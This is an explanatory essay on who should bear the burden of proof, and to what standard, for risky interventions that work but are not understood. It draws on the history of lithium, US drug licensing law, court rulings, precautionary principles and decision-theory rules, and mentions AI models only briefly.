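# Burden of proof for high-risk interventions that work but are not understood

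## Burden of proof and causal understanding

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence on a disputed question. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The idea comes from the courts, but it also applies when regulators, hospitals and engineers must decide about a drug, an operation or a machine with incomplete evidence. The decision is hardest when the intervention appears to work, could do serious harm, and has no known mechanism (the chain of causes that produces its effect). This has been true of many new operations, and it is true of today's most capable AI models.

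Lithium is the classic medical case of a treatment that works but is not fully understood. Psychiatrists prescribe this salt for bipolar disorder, an illness in which periods of mania alternate with depression. Its modern use dates to 1949, when the Australian psychiatrist John Cade described its effect on manic patients. According to *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025), all the major guidelines now recommend it as the first choice for preventing new episodes. The paper reviews the explanations proposed over the past seventy-five years, from uric acid to biological rhythms, and concludes that a full explanation is still missing.

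Cade seems to have started from a mistake. He suspected that an excess of urates, the salts of uric acid, caused mania, and he tried lithium because lithium urate dissolves well. His guinea pigs went quiet after he injected them. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the theory completely false and attributes the animals' behaviour to the painful ulcers that lithium causes when injected into the abdomen. Later theories have not done much better. One of the most influential was that lithium works by depleting inositol, a substance that cells use in signalling. But when Belmaker's laboratory tried another compound that lowers inositol in the brain, it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests. Sakrajda and Rybakowski are more hopeful about this pathway than Belmaker, but they do not claim that anyone knows how lithium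 works.

Doctors can debate how well lithium works without knowing why it works, because they have outcome evidence, meaning trials and records of use that show an effect without explaining it. *Lithium, Inflammation and Neuroinflammation with Emphasis on Bipolar Disorder* reports that about 30% of treated patients respond fully and another 33% respond in part. Belmaker accepts that lithium beats a placebo but doubts that it is any better than rival drugs. In one trial he discusses, 41% of patients on lithium stayed free of episodes, compared with 31% on valproate, an epilepsy drug, and he thinks the gap is too small to settle a doctor's choice.

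### Who, what and how strongly

If a health ministry had had to rule on lithium in 1950, it would have needed to decide whether the evidence had to come from Cade or from colleagues who wanted to stop the treatment. It would also have needed to decide what that evidence had to show. Calming manic patients might have been enough, or someone might also have had to establish a safe dose or explain the effect. Finally, the ministry would have needed to set a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. A lenient ministry might have accepted Cade's dozen or so cases, while a strict one would have asked for a controlled trial.

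People conflate these questions in debate. A critic who calls a treatment "unproven" may mean that its promoters have supplied no evidence, that they have shown the wrong thing, or that they have shown the right thing too weakly. Lithium faced the last complaint. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou published a controlled trial of the drug in 1970, and another psychiatrist, Barry Blackwell, attacked its method as unconvincing. According to Belmaker, such critics delayed lithium's use in Britain and the United States.

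American courts routinely separate the question of who bears the burden of proof from the question of how strong the proof must be. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives of a food distributor claimed overtime pay, and the company replied that the law exempted it from paying. The company had the burden of proving the exemption, and the parties disagreed about the standard of proof. The trial court required "clear and convincing" evidence and found against the company. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough, meaning the company had to show only that the exemption more likely than not applied. This is the ordinary standard in civil cases, and the Court reasoned that it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. Stricter standards apply where a statute or the Constitution requires them. The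 constitutional examples include cases where a mistake would weigh heavily on one side, such as when the state confines someone to a mental hospital or ends a parent's rights.

### When the evidence is silent

Lawyers have used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to produce evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge is still undecided at the end. O'Connor (1994), in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, traces the distinction to a Massachusetts judgment of 1833, under which the burden of production passes to the other side once one party has made a prima facie case, while the burden of persuasion stays where it began. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* points out that a party can meet the burden of production with much less evidence than the burden of persuasion requires.

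The same distinction applies to medicines. A law that requires a manufacturer to publish its trial results, but leaves it free to sell the drug, imposes a burden of production. A law that keeps the drug off the market until the regulator is convinced adds a burden of persuasion. The manufacturer might run identical trials under both laws, but the laws set different defaults for what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. Patients can buy the drug under the first law but not under the second.

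*Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005) shows how the burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is close. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, rejected the schooling their county offered and asked it to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the school district. After a federal court held that the district bore the burden, the administrative judge reconsidered the dispute, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, under the usual rule that whoever seeks to change the present state of affairs bears the risk of failing to prove the case.

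O'Connor remarks that very few such cases end in a tie. That may be true at a hearing, where each side has had a chance to call witnesses, but a new treatment normally starts with an inconclusive record, so the default matters much more. The default also favours one side without requiring that side to do anything. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) takes an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which an owner wants an investor to put money into his property and a second man opposes it. The investor will invest only if he becomes convinced that the property is profitable, so the opponent can win without saying anything.

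"The present state of affairs" is an unreliable guide outside court, though, because it means withholding a drug that no one has taken but continuing to use one that has been on sale for thirty years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* accordingly treats "reversing" the burden as a less useful idea than asking which claim needs proof, which side must supply it, and what kind of evidence is enough.

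### A rule for the standard

Any default will sometimes lead to wrongful approval of an intervention that does net harm, or wrongful refusal of one that would do net good. Statisticians distinguish type I errors (finding an effect that does not exist) from type II errors (missing one that does), but which type leads to wrongful approval depends on what is being tested. A type I error leads to approving a useless drug in a trial of whether the drug helps, but to refusing a harmless one in a study of whether it injures people.

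The simplest rule for the standard of proof weighs the two possible mistakes, approving an unsafe intervention and refusing a safe one, against each other. Let B be the benefit of an intervention if it is safe, H the harm if it is not, and p the probability that it is not. B and H are measured relative to what people would have if the intervention were refused, so refusal has a value of zero.

| | Safe (probability 1 − p) | Unsafe (probability p) |
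|---|---|---|
| Approve | +B | −H |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of approval is each payoff times its probability, added up:

(1 − p)B − pH

This is positive when (1 − p)B is greater than pH. Moving the terms in p to one side gives B > p(B + H), and so:

**p < B/(B + H)**

If a treatment has B = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1/100, so approval makes sense only if the chance that the treatment is unsafe is below 1%. If the true chance is 2% and a regulator approves a hundred such treatments, on average 98 of them yield a gain of 1 each and two cause a loss of 99 each, for a total of 98 − 198 = −100. The threshold is 50% only when B equals H, and the treatment then need only be more likely safe than not. This is the preponderance standard of the civil courts, which use it because they regard the two possible mistakes as equally bad.

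A large possible harm therefore does not determine the standard by itself. If H is still 99 but the treatment is the only one available for a fatal illness, B might also be 99, and a regulator could then accept a risk of just under 50%.

The formula does not include the mechanism, so knowing the mechanism matters only if it changes the estimates of p, H or B. Anyone who uses expected value to justify requiring an explanation before approval has to argue that harm is more likely without one, or that p cannot be estimated without one.

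### When nobody knows the probabilities

That second possibility is the rule's weakest point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have only partial or imprecise probabilities, or none. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. Some writers use "ignorance" for what the encyclopedia calls "uncertainty".

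One of them is Solum (1994), who in *You Prove It! Why Should I?* gives the example of choosing between ice cream and celery. Celery is worth 2 either way. Ice cream is worth 5 if it is just right and 1 if it is too cold. At even odds, the ice cream has an expected value of 3 and is the better choice. (In the terms used above, B is 3 and H is 1, so ice cream stays the better choice until the chance of its being too cold reaches 75%.) Without the odds, the expected value can't be calculated. Solum considers three ways to choose in that case: guess that the possibilities are equally likely, take the option with the best worst case, or take the option with the best best case. He finds no conclusive argument for any of them as a general rule.

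These decision rules give very different results when applied to approvals. The worst case of approving is −H and the worst case of refusing is 0, so a regulator who looks only at worst cases refuses everything that could do net harm, while one who looks only at best cases approves everything that could do good. Neither would change their decision after learning that the harm was rarer than people had feared, unless the evidence ruled it out altogether. A regulator who assumes even odds approves whenever B exceeds H, but the odds depend on how the possibilities are divided. For the same treatment, "safe" and "unsafe" give a 50% chance of harm, while "safe", "harmful at once" and "harmful after years" give 67%.

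The same encyclopedia article also covers minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the outcome one got and the best one could have got. It equals H after a wrongful approval and B after a wrongful refusal, so the rule also favors approval when B exceeds H. It doesn't require probabilities, but it does require values for B and H, which may be just as hard to obtain. Precautionary principles, which hold that uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to delay protection, also try to guide decisions when probabilities are unknown.

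The rule is crude even with good probability estimates. It adds gains and losses together as if one person received both, when the benefit may go to a company's customers and the harm to their neighbours. It leaves out any special aversion to large losses. It also allows only approval or refusal, although a regulator can often wait and learn more before deciding.

### Knowing why it works and knowing how it fails

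People who say that "nobody understands" an intervention may mean that nobody knows why it works, or that nobody knows its failure modes, which are the particular ways it can go wrong, with their triggers and consequences. Knowing the failure modes matters more for safety, because p and H are both about failure.

Lithium's history shows that doctors can learn to use a drug safely without understanding why it works. Cardiologists once recommended lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to heart patients who had to avoid ordinary salt. They abandoned the practice after a wave of deaths from lithium poisoning. According to Belmaker, lithium became usable in psychiatry because the flame spectrometer let laboratories easily measure the lithium in a patient's blood. Schou began with dogs and found that he could give the drug safely if he kept the blood level within a certain range. He found that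 range by trial, not from a theory of mania. According to *Lithium, the gold standard drug for bipolar disorder*, patients on the drug need monitoring because the margin is narrow.

Doctors learned decades ago how lithium poisons people and how to see it coming, but they still cannot say why it steadies mood. For poisoning, they moved from something like ignorance to something like risk without finding the mechanism behind the drug's benefit.

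A correct account of how a drug produces its benefit can still leave out its harms. Antipsychotics have a textbook mechanism, which is to block dopamine receptors in the brain. Yet Belmaker blames the newer ones for an epidemic of diabetes and obesity among patients, and the older ones carry a risk of tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements.

Experience with an intervention reveals only the failures that have had time to happen. A blood test guards against acute lithium poisoning, but Belmaker notes growing concern about what years of lithium do to the kidneys and the parathyroid gland. Research into mechanisms may help here. Sakrajda and Rybakowski cite a finding that lithium's action on the enzyme GSK-3β, a leading candidate for explaining its benefit, might also contribute to kidney decline.

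## The view that the proponent must show safety first

Someone usually has to be hurt before experience reveals a failure. People who hold that the proponent must show safety first consider this reason enough to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell the drug, perform the operation or switch on the machine. By default, nobody uses the intervention outside tests until that person or company has met a stated standard.

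Proponents are normally in the best position to investigate their own product. A manufacturer knows what is in it, can test it before anyone else sees it, and can pay for the tests out of expected sales. Van den Belt's *Biotechnology, the US-EU dispute and the Precautionary Principle* quotes supporters of precaution who argued in 1999 that proof should come from the party that stands to benefit and is most likely to have the information.

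This argument is stronger when nobody knows how an intervention works. A critic who knows how a chemical acts on the body can sometimes predict an injury. Without such knowledge, critics have little to reason from, and a law that makes them prove harm leaves them to collect evidence from people who are already injured. Injured people also have difficulty proving the cause. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account of a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists, objects that victims must prove that a particular product caused the damage.

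Wrongful refusal is also often easier to correct than wrongful approval. If a regulator refuses a safe drug and approves it a year later, patients lose a year's benefit, but withdrawing a harmful drug doesn't restore a kidney it has destroyed. The argument is weaker for fatal illnesses, because later approval can't help patients who died waiting.

Supporters also appeal to history. Holdway, in *Reducing Uncertainty*, lists DDT, asbestos, PCBs (once common in electrical equipment) and CFCs (the old refrigerator gases), all of which did serious damage after the best science of the day had cleared them. But the benefits lost through excessive caution leave few records, so a list of disasters can't show whether too little caution is a more common mistake than too much. Requiring proof of safety also might not have kept CFCs off the market. They are not very toxic to breathe, and a manufacturer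 in the 1930s could have passed any reasonable safety test, since nobody thought to test their effect on the ozone layer.

### Drug licensing

American drug law is the best-known example of this approach. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect after sixty days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, stepped in, so a company did not need the agency's explicit approval.

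Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete and asking for more data. Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962. A new drug could no longer be sold until the FDA approved it, and the agency had to refuse if the company's tests did not show that the drug was safe.

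The amendments also required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect they claim for it. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect stated on its label. The definition doesn't mention mechanism. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and its US prescribing information still lists the drug's mechanism as unknown.

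The FDA can call a drug safe even if it has harmful side effects, because the agency weighs risks against benefits, much as the rule p < B/(B + H) does. It therefore accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. People who think the proponent must show safety first, such as supporters of some proposals for licensing AI models, need not also require an explanation of how the intervention works.

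### The incentive to find out

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence proponents gather. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri (2007), as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that proponents have a reason to gather information if they must show safety, but may deliberately avoid gathering it if their product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

Suppose a company expects to earn 100 from a drug, and a safety test costs 10 and has a 20% chance of revealing a harm that would end all sales. If the company tests, it expects to earn 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If it may sell without testing, it expects to earn 100 by skipping the test, so it has a financial reason not to test. If the law requires the test before sale, skipping it earns nothing, so the company does better by testing.

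The threat of lawsuits could have a similar effect. If an undetected harm would later cost the company L in damages, selling the drug untested is worth 100 − 0.2L, and testing becomes the better choice once L exceeds 150. But the threat works only if victims can win in court, and it is hard to prove that a drug caused an injury when nobody knows how the drug acts.

Arcuri's argument has a gap, because a company that needs approval wants favourable results, whether or not they are accurate. It might run several trials and submit the best one, or choose patients who are unlikely to react badly. The incentive is useful only if the regulator can see every trial and has the expertise to judge the design. Under those conditions, requiring proof may even encourage invention. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, argue that precautionary rules tend to prompt new methods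 and products, although they concede that some applications of the rules may block particular innovations.

### Rio and Wingspread

The most famous wording of the precautionary principle doesn't mention a burden of proof on the proponent, though people often cite the principle as the source of that burden. That wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, which its 32 participants wrote in a private capacity, does place the burden of proof on the proponent.

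| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Effect of uncertainty | It is no excuse for delay | Precautionary measures should go ahead despite it |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be cost-effective | None stated |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |
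| Standard of proof | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Rio Declaration rules out lack of full certainty as a reason for doing nothing. A government could comply and still require its own environment agency to prove that a chemical is dangerous, as long as it didn't demand full certainty. That would lower the standard of proof for restricting the chemical without shifting the burden to the manufacturer. The Wingspread Statement would require the manufacturer to make the case for safety, but it doesn't specify how strong that case must be.

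The World Charter for Nature, an older United Nations document (1982) that Holdway quotes, comes closer to the problem of unexplained interventions. Under the Charter, activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed where their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Even this wording concerns adverse effects rather than mechanism, so an unexplained drug with well-studied side effects could come close to meeting it. But nobody fully understands the adverse effects of anything, so the Charter would need a more modest standard to avoid prohibiting nearly every activity it covers.

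### The European Commission's guidance

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is much more detailed. It appeared during trade disputes with the United States, which had successfully challenged a European ban on hormone-treated beef. The document was partly meant to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to protect their own producers.

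The Commission allows use of the principle only when someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Not knowing how an intervention works would therefore not be enough, and an official would also have to name a possible harm.

Any measure that follows must treat comparable cases alike and fit with earlier measures in similar areas. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, review the measure as the science develops, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The measure must also be proportionate, meaning that it matches the threat and is no more burdensome than needed. The Commission interprets this as fitting the measure to a level of protection that politicians have chosen, without aiming at zero risk. If blood tests provide that level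 of protection against lithium poisoning, for example, a ban on lithium is disproportionate. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

The Commission accepts that a particular measure may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but refuses to make this a general rule. It observes that countries which require approval before sale have already reversed the burden for products they regard as dangerous from the outset, since a business must do the scientific work before it can sell them. For other products, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary, names medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions to the normal arrangement, in which consumers must show that a product is dangerous. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports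 that most experts don't think the principle by itself calls for reversing the burden.

Besides appealing to precaution, people who want the proponent to show safety first must also argue that an unexplained intervention should be treated like medicines and pesticides, because of what it could do or because only its maker can investigate it.

### When the worst case should decide

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly when caution should take priority. One candidate is maximin, a rule Solum discusses, which selects the option with the best worst case, but it is too cautious for general use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another with an option that yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst case is 6 rather than 5. If the first scenario has a 99% chance of occurring, the expected values are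 6.99 and 14.90, so following maximin lowers the expected value by almost eight units to improve the worst case by one.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to decisions that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
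3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

A hypothetical, unexplained injection that smooths wrinkles meets all four conditions. Nobody can estimate how often it will damage facial nerves ten years later, but similar injections have done so. People can live well with wrinkles, and most would regard permanent facial paralysis as unacceptable. The regulator should therefore refuse the injection until its maker can supply better evidence. An equally unexplained drug for a fatal illness fails the second condition, because the guaranteed minimum is death and patients care a great deal about anything better.

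Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. When the conditions hold, several rules that often disagree with maximin agree with it. For example, minimax regret would also refuse the wrinkle injection, since the possible harm is larger than the benefit. Gardiner's core case therefore gives little guidance about which rule to follow when a condition fails, as it does in most hard decisions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) more directly disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about precaution, even in the core cases, and offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation as a better match.

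The importance of the first condition is also open to question. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends attention to worst cases as a form of risk-avoidance rather than ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. If that is right, a regulator could have reason to give extra weight to a terrible outcome even when its probability is known.

The economist Alan Randall (2011) proposes a rule with adjustable thresholds E, T and R. If the evidence for a threat is stronger than E, and the threat is more serious than T, the response should be more potent than R. "Threat" here combines the size of the harm with its likelihood, and responses range from preventing the harm to adapting to it afterwards. Randall wants a response both to protect people and to produce new evidence. A response that is likely to produce more new evidence can be justified by weaker existing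 evidence and a smaller threat.

Randall's formula fits unexplained interventions well. A rule that confines a new drug to supervised trials will produce a lot of information, so a regulator could impose it on a modest suspicion. A permanent ban produces almost no information and would need a stronger case. But the formula begins with evidence of a threat, and someone has to supply that evidence before the proponent has to respond.

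### Steel's procedure, applied to lithium

Steel starts from a dilemma that critics pose for all precautionary principles. A weak version holds only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, which seems too obvious to be useful. A strong version requires precaution against every plausible and serious hazard, and it contradicts itself because precautions have hazards of their own, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses.

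Steel rejects two popular solutions. Some writers apply the principle only to harms supported by a minimum level of evidence, but the evidence for a precaution's side effects can reach that level too. Others count only the danger that is salient in the context. This would let a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection ignore the risk of breeding resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm.

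His own version has three parts. The first is a meta-principle that no one may use uncertainty as a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The second, the "tripod", is the form of a usable rule: if an activity meets a harm condition under a given knowledge condition, decision-makers should take a stated precaution. The third is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule must not also recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

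The imaginary health ministry ruling on lithium in 1950 has Cade's reports of calmer patients and reports of deaths among heart patients who used lithium as a salt substitute, but it does not know how lithium works. It is considering unrestricted sale, a ban, and hospital treatment with regular blood tests.

The ministry first sets a safety target. It might decide that its choice should kill or permanently injure no more than one patient in a thousand each year. This figure is invented, and choosing one is a value judgment. The harm condition is failure to meet the target. The ministry then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that leads to consistent advice.

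| Knowledge condition | Unrestricted sale | Ban | Hospital use with blood tests | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ruled the harm out | Met | Met | Met | No |
| Someone can describe a plausible route to the harm | Met | Met | Met | No |
| Doctors have recorded such harm | Met | Not met | Not met | Yes |

The first condition is useless because nobody has ruled out harm from any of the three options. The second also fails, because unrestricted sale could poison people, a ban could leave manic patients to die from exhaustion or suicide, and a hospital could misread a blood test. Only the third condition rules out unrestricted sale without also ruling out the remedies. Hospital treatment is then preferable to a ban on grounds of efficiency, provided that it can meet the target, because patients keep whatever benefit lithium has. Doctors who want wider use must make their case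 from the hospital records. The ministry never needs to know why lithium works.

The example also shows two weaknesses. Hospital treatment passes partly because nobody has tried it yet, so the ministry would need to repeat the exercise as soon as results came in. The ban passes because deaths from the lack of a treatment are rarely recorded as such. A knowledge condition that relies on recorded harm will therefore tend to underestimate the harm done by refusal.

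Steel allows precaution to influence both how scientists assess evidence and how regulators act on it. In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson argues that this counts the same harm two or three times. Suppose toxicologists believe that a drug has a 1% chance of causing serious injury but report 3% to be safe. A regulator who could justify accepting 3% insists on 1%, also to be safe. A drug then passes only if the toxicologists' real estimate is no more than a third of 1%. Either margin alone would have put the limit at 1%, so the combined test is three times stricter than either side intended. The remedy is to add the safety margin once, at a stage where everyone can see it. Manson also complains that Steel leaves terms such as "catastrophic" vague, which matters because the harm condition depends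 on them.

### "Nothing can be proved safe"

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm (2002) objected that precaution demands too much and would halt all progress. No number of healthy patients proves that the next one will be unharmed, so a proponent could never meet a requirement to prove the absence of risk.

Van den Belt quotes the French campaign group Attac, which wanted the precautionary principle to apply to genetically modified crops until scientists had proved a "total absence of risk". He also describes how Greenpeace demanded an immediate stop to the growing of all such crops when monarch caterpillars in a 1999 laboratory study sickened after eating leaves dusted with pollen from modified maize. Later research found no effect on monarch populations in the American Midwest, where farmers grew the maize on a large scale.

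But proponents don't have to be certain that an intervention is safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they must show safety up to a certain threshold before they may go ahead, instead of opponents having to show harm up to a threshold before anyone can stop them. Toxicologists already work this way. They take a dose that appears acceptable in animals, divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, and treat the result as acceptable for people. The factor allows for differences between species and other gaps in knowledge, and a company can meet the resulting limit without proving that no harm is possible.

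Van den Belt concludes that shifting the burden makes sense only if the law also specifies the standard of proof. He compares criminal trials, where a very demanding standard protects the innocent but lets more of the guilty go free, so a workable system has to balance the two. If regulators can raise the standard after each new study, a company might face endless requests for reassurance, so he recommends a standard protocol for the assessment. Harris and Holm's objection therefore works against Attac's demand, and against any law that puts the burden on the proponent without stating what would discharge it. It doesn't apply to the 1962 amendments, under which companies have won approval for thousands of drugs.

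### Sharing the burden

Arcuri also suggests dividing the burden of proof. Those who want to regulate an activity would have to provide at least some evidence, but not proof, that it might cause serious or irreversible harm. Proponents would have to provide certain information about the activity to get it approved.

In legal terms, opponents would have a light burden of production, and the law could then place the burden of persuasion on the proponent. This would spare harmless products an expensive investigation and prevent opponents from blocking something merely by imagining a disaster. The opponents' evidence would also serve as the initial evidence of a threat that Randall's formula requires.

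Opponents of an unexplained intervention may have no direct evidence that it is dangerous. They can't point to a dangerous mechanism, because nobody knows the mechanism, or to injuries before anyone has used it. Their share of the burden must therefore be light enough to meet with other evidence, such as harm caused by similar interventions. Alternatively, a legislature can settle that part of the question in advance for a whole class of products. Congress has already decided that new drugs are risky enough to need trials, so the FDA can ask for them without any critic first showing that a particular pill might be dangerous.

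## The view that those who would restrict must show harm

The opposite default allows an intervention until someone shows that it does harm. A regulator who wants to stop the sale of a product, or a critic who wants hospitals to abandon an operation, then carries the burden of proof. Most consumer goods reach the market this way.

Supporters of this view argue that a critic has to establish only one harm, a definite claim that a study can test. If proponents had to show safety instead, they would have to address every harm anyone can think of, and that list has no obvious end when nobody understands the intervention. Supporters also do not accept the lack of an explanation as grounds for suspicion, because many good treatments came into use long before anyone could explain them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s.

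The familiar alternative is often just as poorly understood. *Safety, risk and the precautionary principle* gives the example of oilseed rape that survives weedkiller. European regulators put genetically engineered varieties through a long approval process but required no special safety review for those produced by selection or mutation breeding, even though scientists knew much less about the molecular basis of resistance in these conventional varieties. If ignorance of the mechanism were the reason for caution, regulators should have been more cautious about the conventional varieties than the engineered ones.

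### Sunstein's paralysis objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent and potentially paralysing because every option, including precaution, carries some risk. He is criticising the strong version of the principle, which he defines in an earlier article, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). This version calls for regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

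Regulation can harm people by keeping useful products from them, as when a slow regulator delays a good drug. It can also push people towards substitutes that have their own dangers, or make them poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

One of Sunstein's examples is the American dispute over arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion would kill more than 100 people a year. A stricter limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Economists have estimated that regulation causes one death, through lost income, for every $7 million to $50 million spent. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, but his argument requires only that they could be right. Either limit might kill people, so a principle that prohibits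 every plausible risk of death prohibits both.

Steel's consistency requirement, that a rule must not recommend against its own precaution, provides a test of the objection. Suppose the rule is to avoid any policy that might kill ten people a year. Both arsenic limits break it, so Sunstein is right that the rule gives no guidance. If the figure is fifty, only the old limit breaks it, and the rule recommends the stricter limit without contradiction. In a related reply, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall says Sunstein assumes both that any risk at all can trigger the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal.

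Raising the threshold doesn't always help. If a drug for a fatal disease might kill as many people as its absence would, any threshold rules out both approval and refusal, or neither. The regulator then has to estimate the chance of harm and the sizes of the benefit and the harm, as in the rule p < B/(B + H). Sunstein's objection therefore survives only as a demand to count the victims of a restriction along with the victims of the product.

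That demand doesn't put the burden of proof on critics. A principle against every restriction that might do harm would be just as paralysing, since lifting a restriction can also do harm. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes a more moderate replacement that combines a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks with close attention to costs and benefits, and with policies that steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose.

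Some defenders of precaution reject equal counting. They hold that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to help them, so deaths from a drug it approved matter more than deaths from the lack of a drug it refused. Steel replies that imposing a regulation is also a government action. If a patient dies because the law stopped a willing company from selling her a drug, the government can't easily claim that it merely failed to help.

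### Unseen victims

When regulators approve a harmful drug, reporters can photograph and interview its victims. A patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval looks like any other patient who died of the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a blog post on an economics paper of the same name, describes these patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that overlooking them biases decisions towards delay.

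The effect on the standard of proof can be large. Suppose officials count harms in full but notice only a fraction k of the benefits that patients lose through refusal. Their threshold then falls from B/(B + H) to:

**p < kB/(kB + H)**

If B and H are both 100, the correct threshold is 50%. Officials who notice only a tenth of the lost benefit use a threshold of 10/110, or about 9%. They would refuse a drug with a 20% chance of being unsafe, although its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

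Ordinary psychology also inclines people toward restriction. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, points to loss aversion, which makes a loss feel worse than an equal gain forgone, and to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging risks by how easily examples come to mind. People therefore tend to give more weight to an injury from a new drug, which is a loss and easy to remember, than to the gain they miss when a cure arrives two years late.

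But regulators also face pressure to approve. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, describes how complaints about delay led to congressional hearings in 1979 and a "fast-track" system at the FDA. The average approval time for important new drugs fell by as much as 40%, to 19 months. One fast-track drug, the arthritis treatment Oraflex, proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients, and its maker had to withdraw it in 1982, though some patients said nothing else had helped them as much.

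### Evidence on the cost of delay

Most of the research on the harm from delay concerns the Drug Amendments of 1962, which made companies prove that new drugs work. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a statistical model that estimated the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced about 16.

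| | Before the amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs a year in the United States | 41.5 (1951–62) | 16.1 (1963–70) |
| American introductions for each British one | 1.13 (1960–61) | 0.52 (1966–71) |
| New drugs of doubtful effect or poor value | 16 of 80 (1960–62) | 9 of 94 (1964–70) |

A fall in new drugs would be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore used reviews by the American Medical Association to pick out drugs that might not work, or that worked no better than cheaper alternatives. These are the drugs in the last row. Their share fell from 20% to about 10%, but he calculated that a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The money wasted on such drugs was also about the same fraction of the total benefit from new drugs in both periods. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the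 same data, and that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

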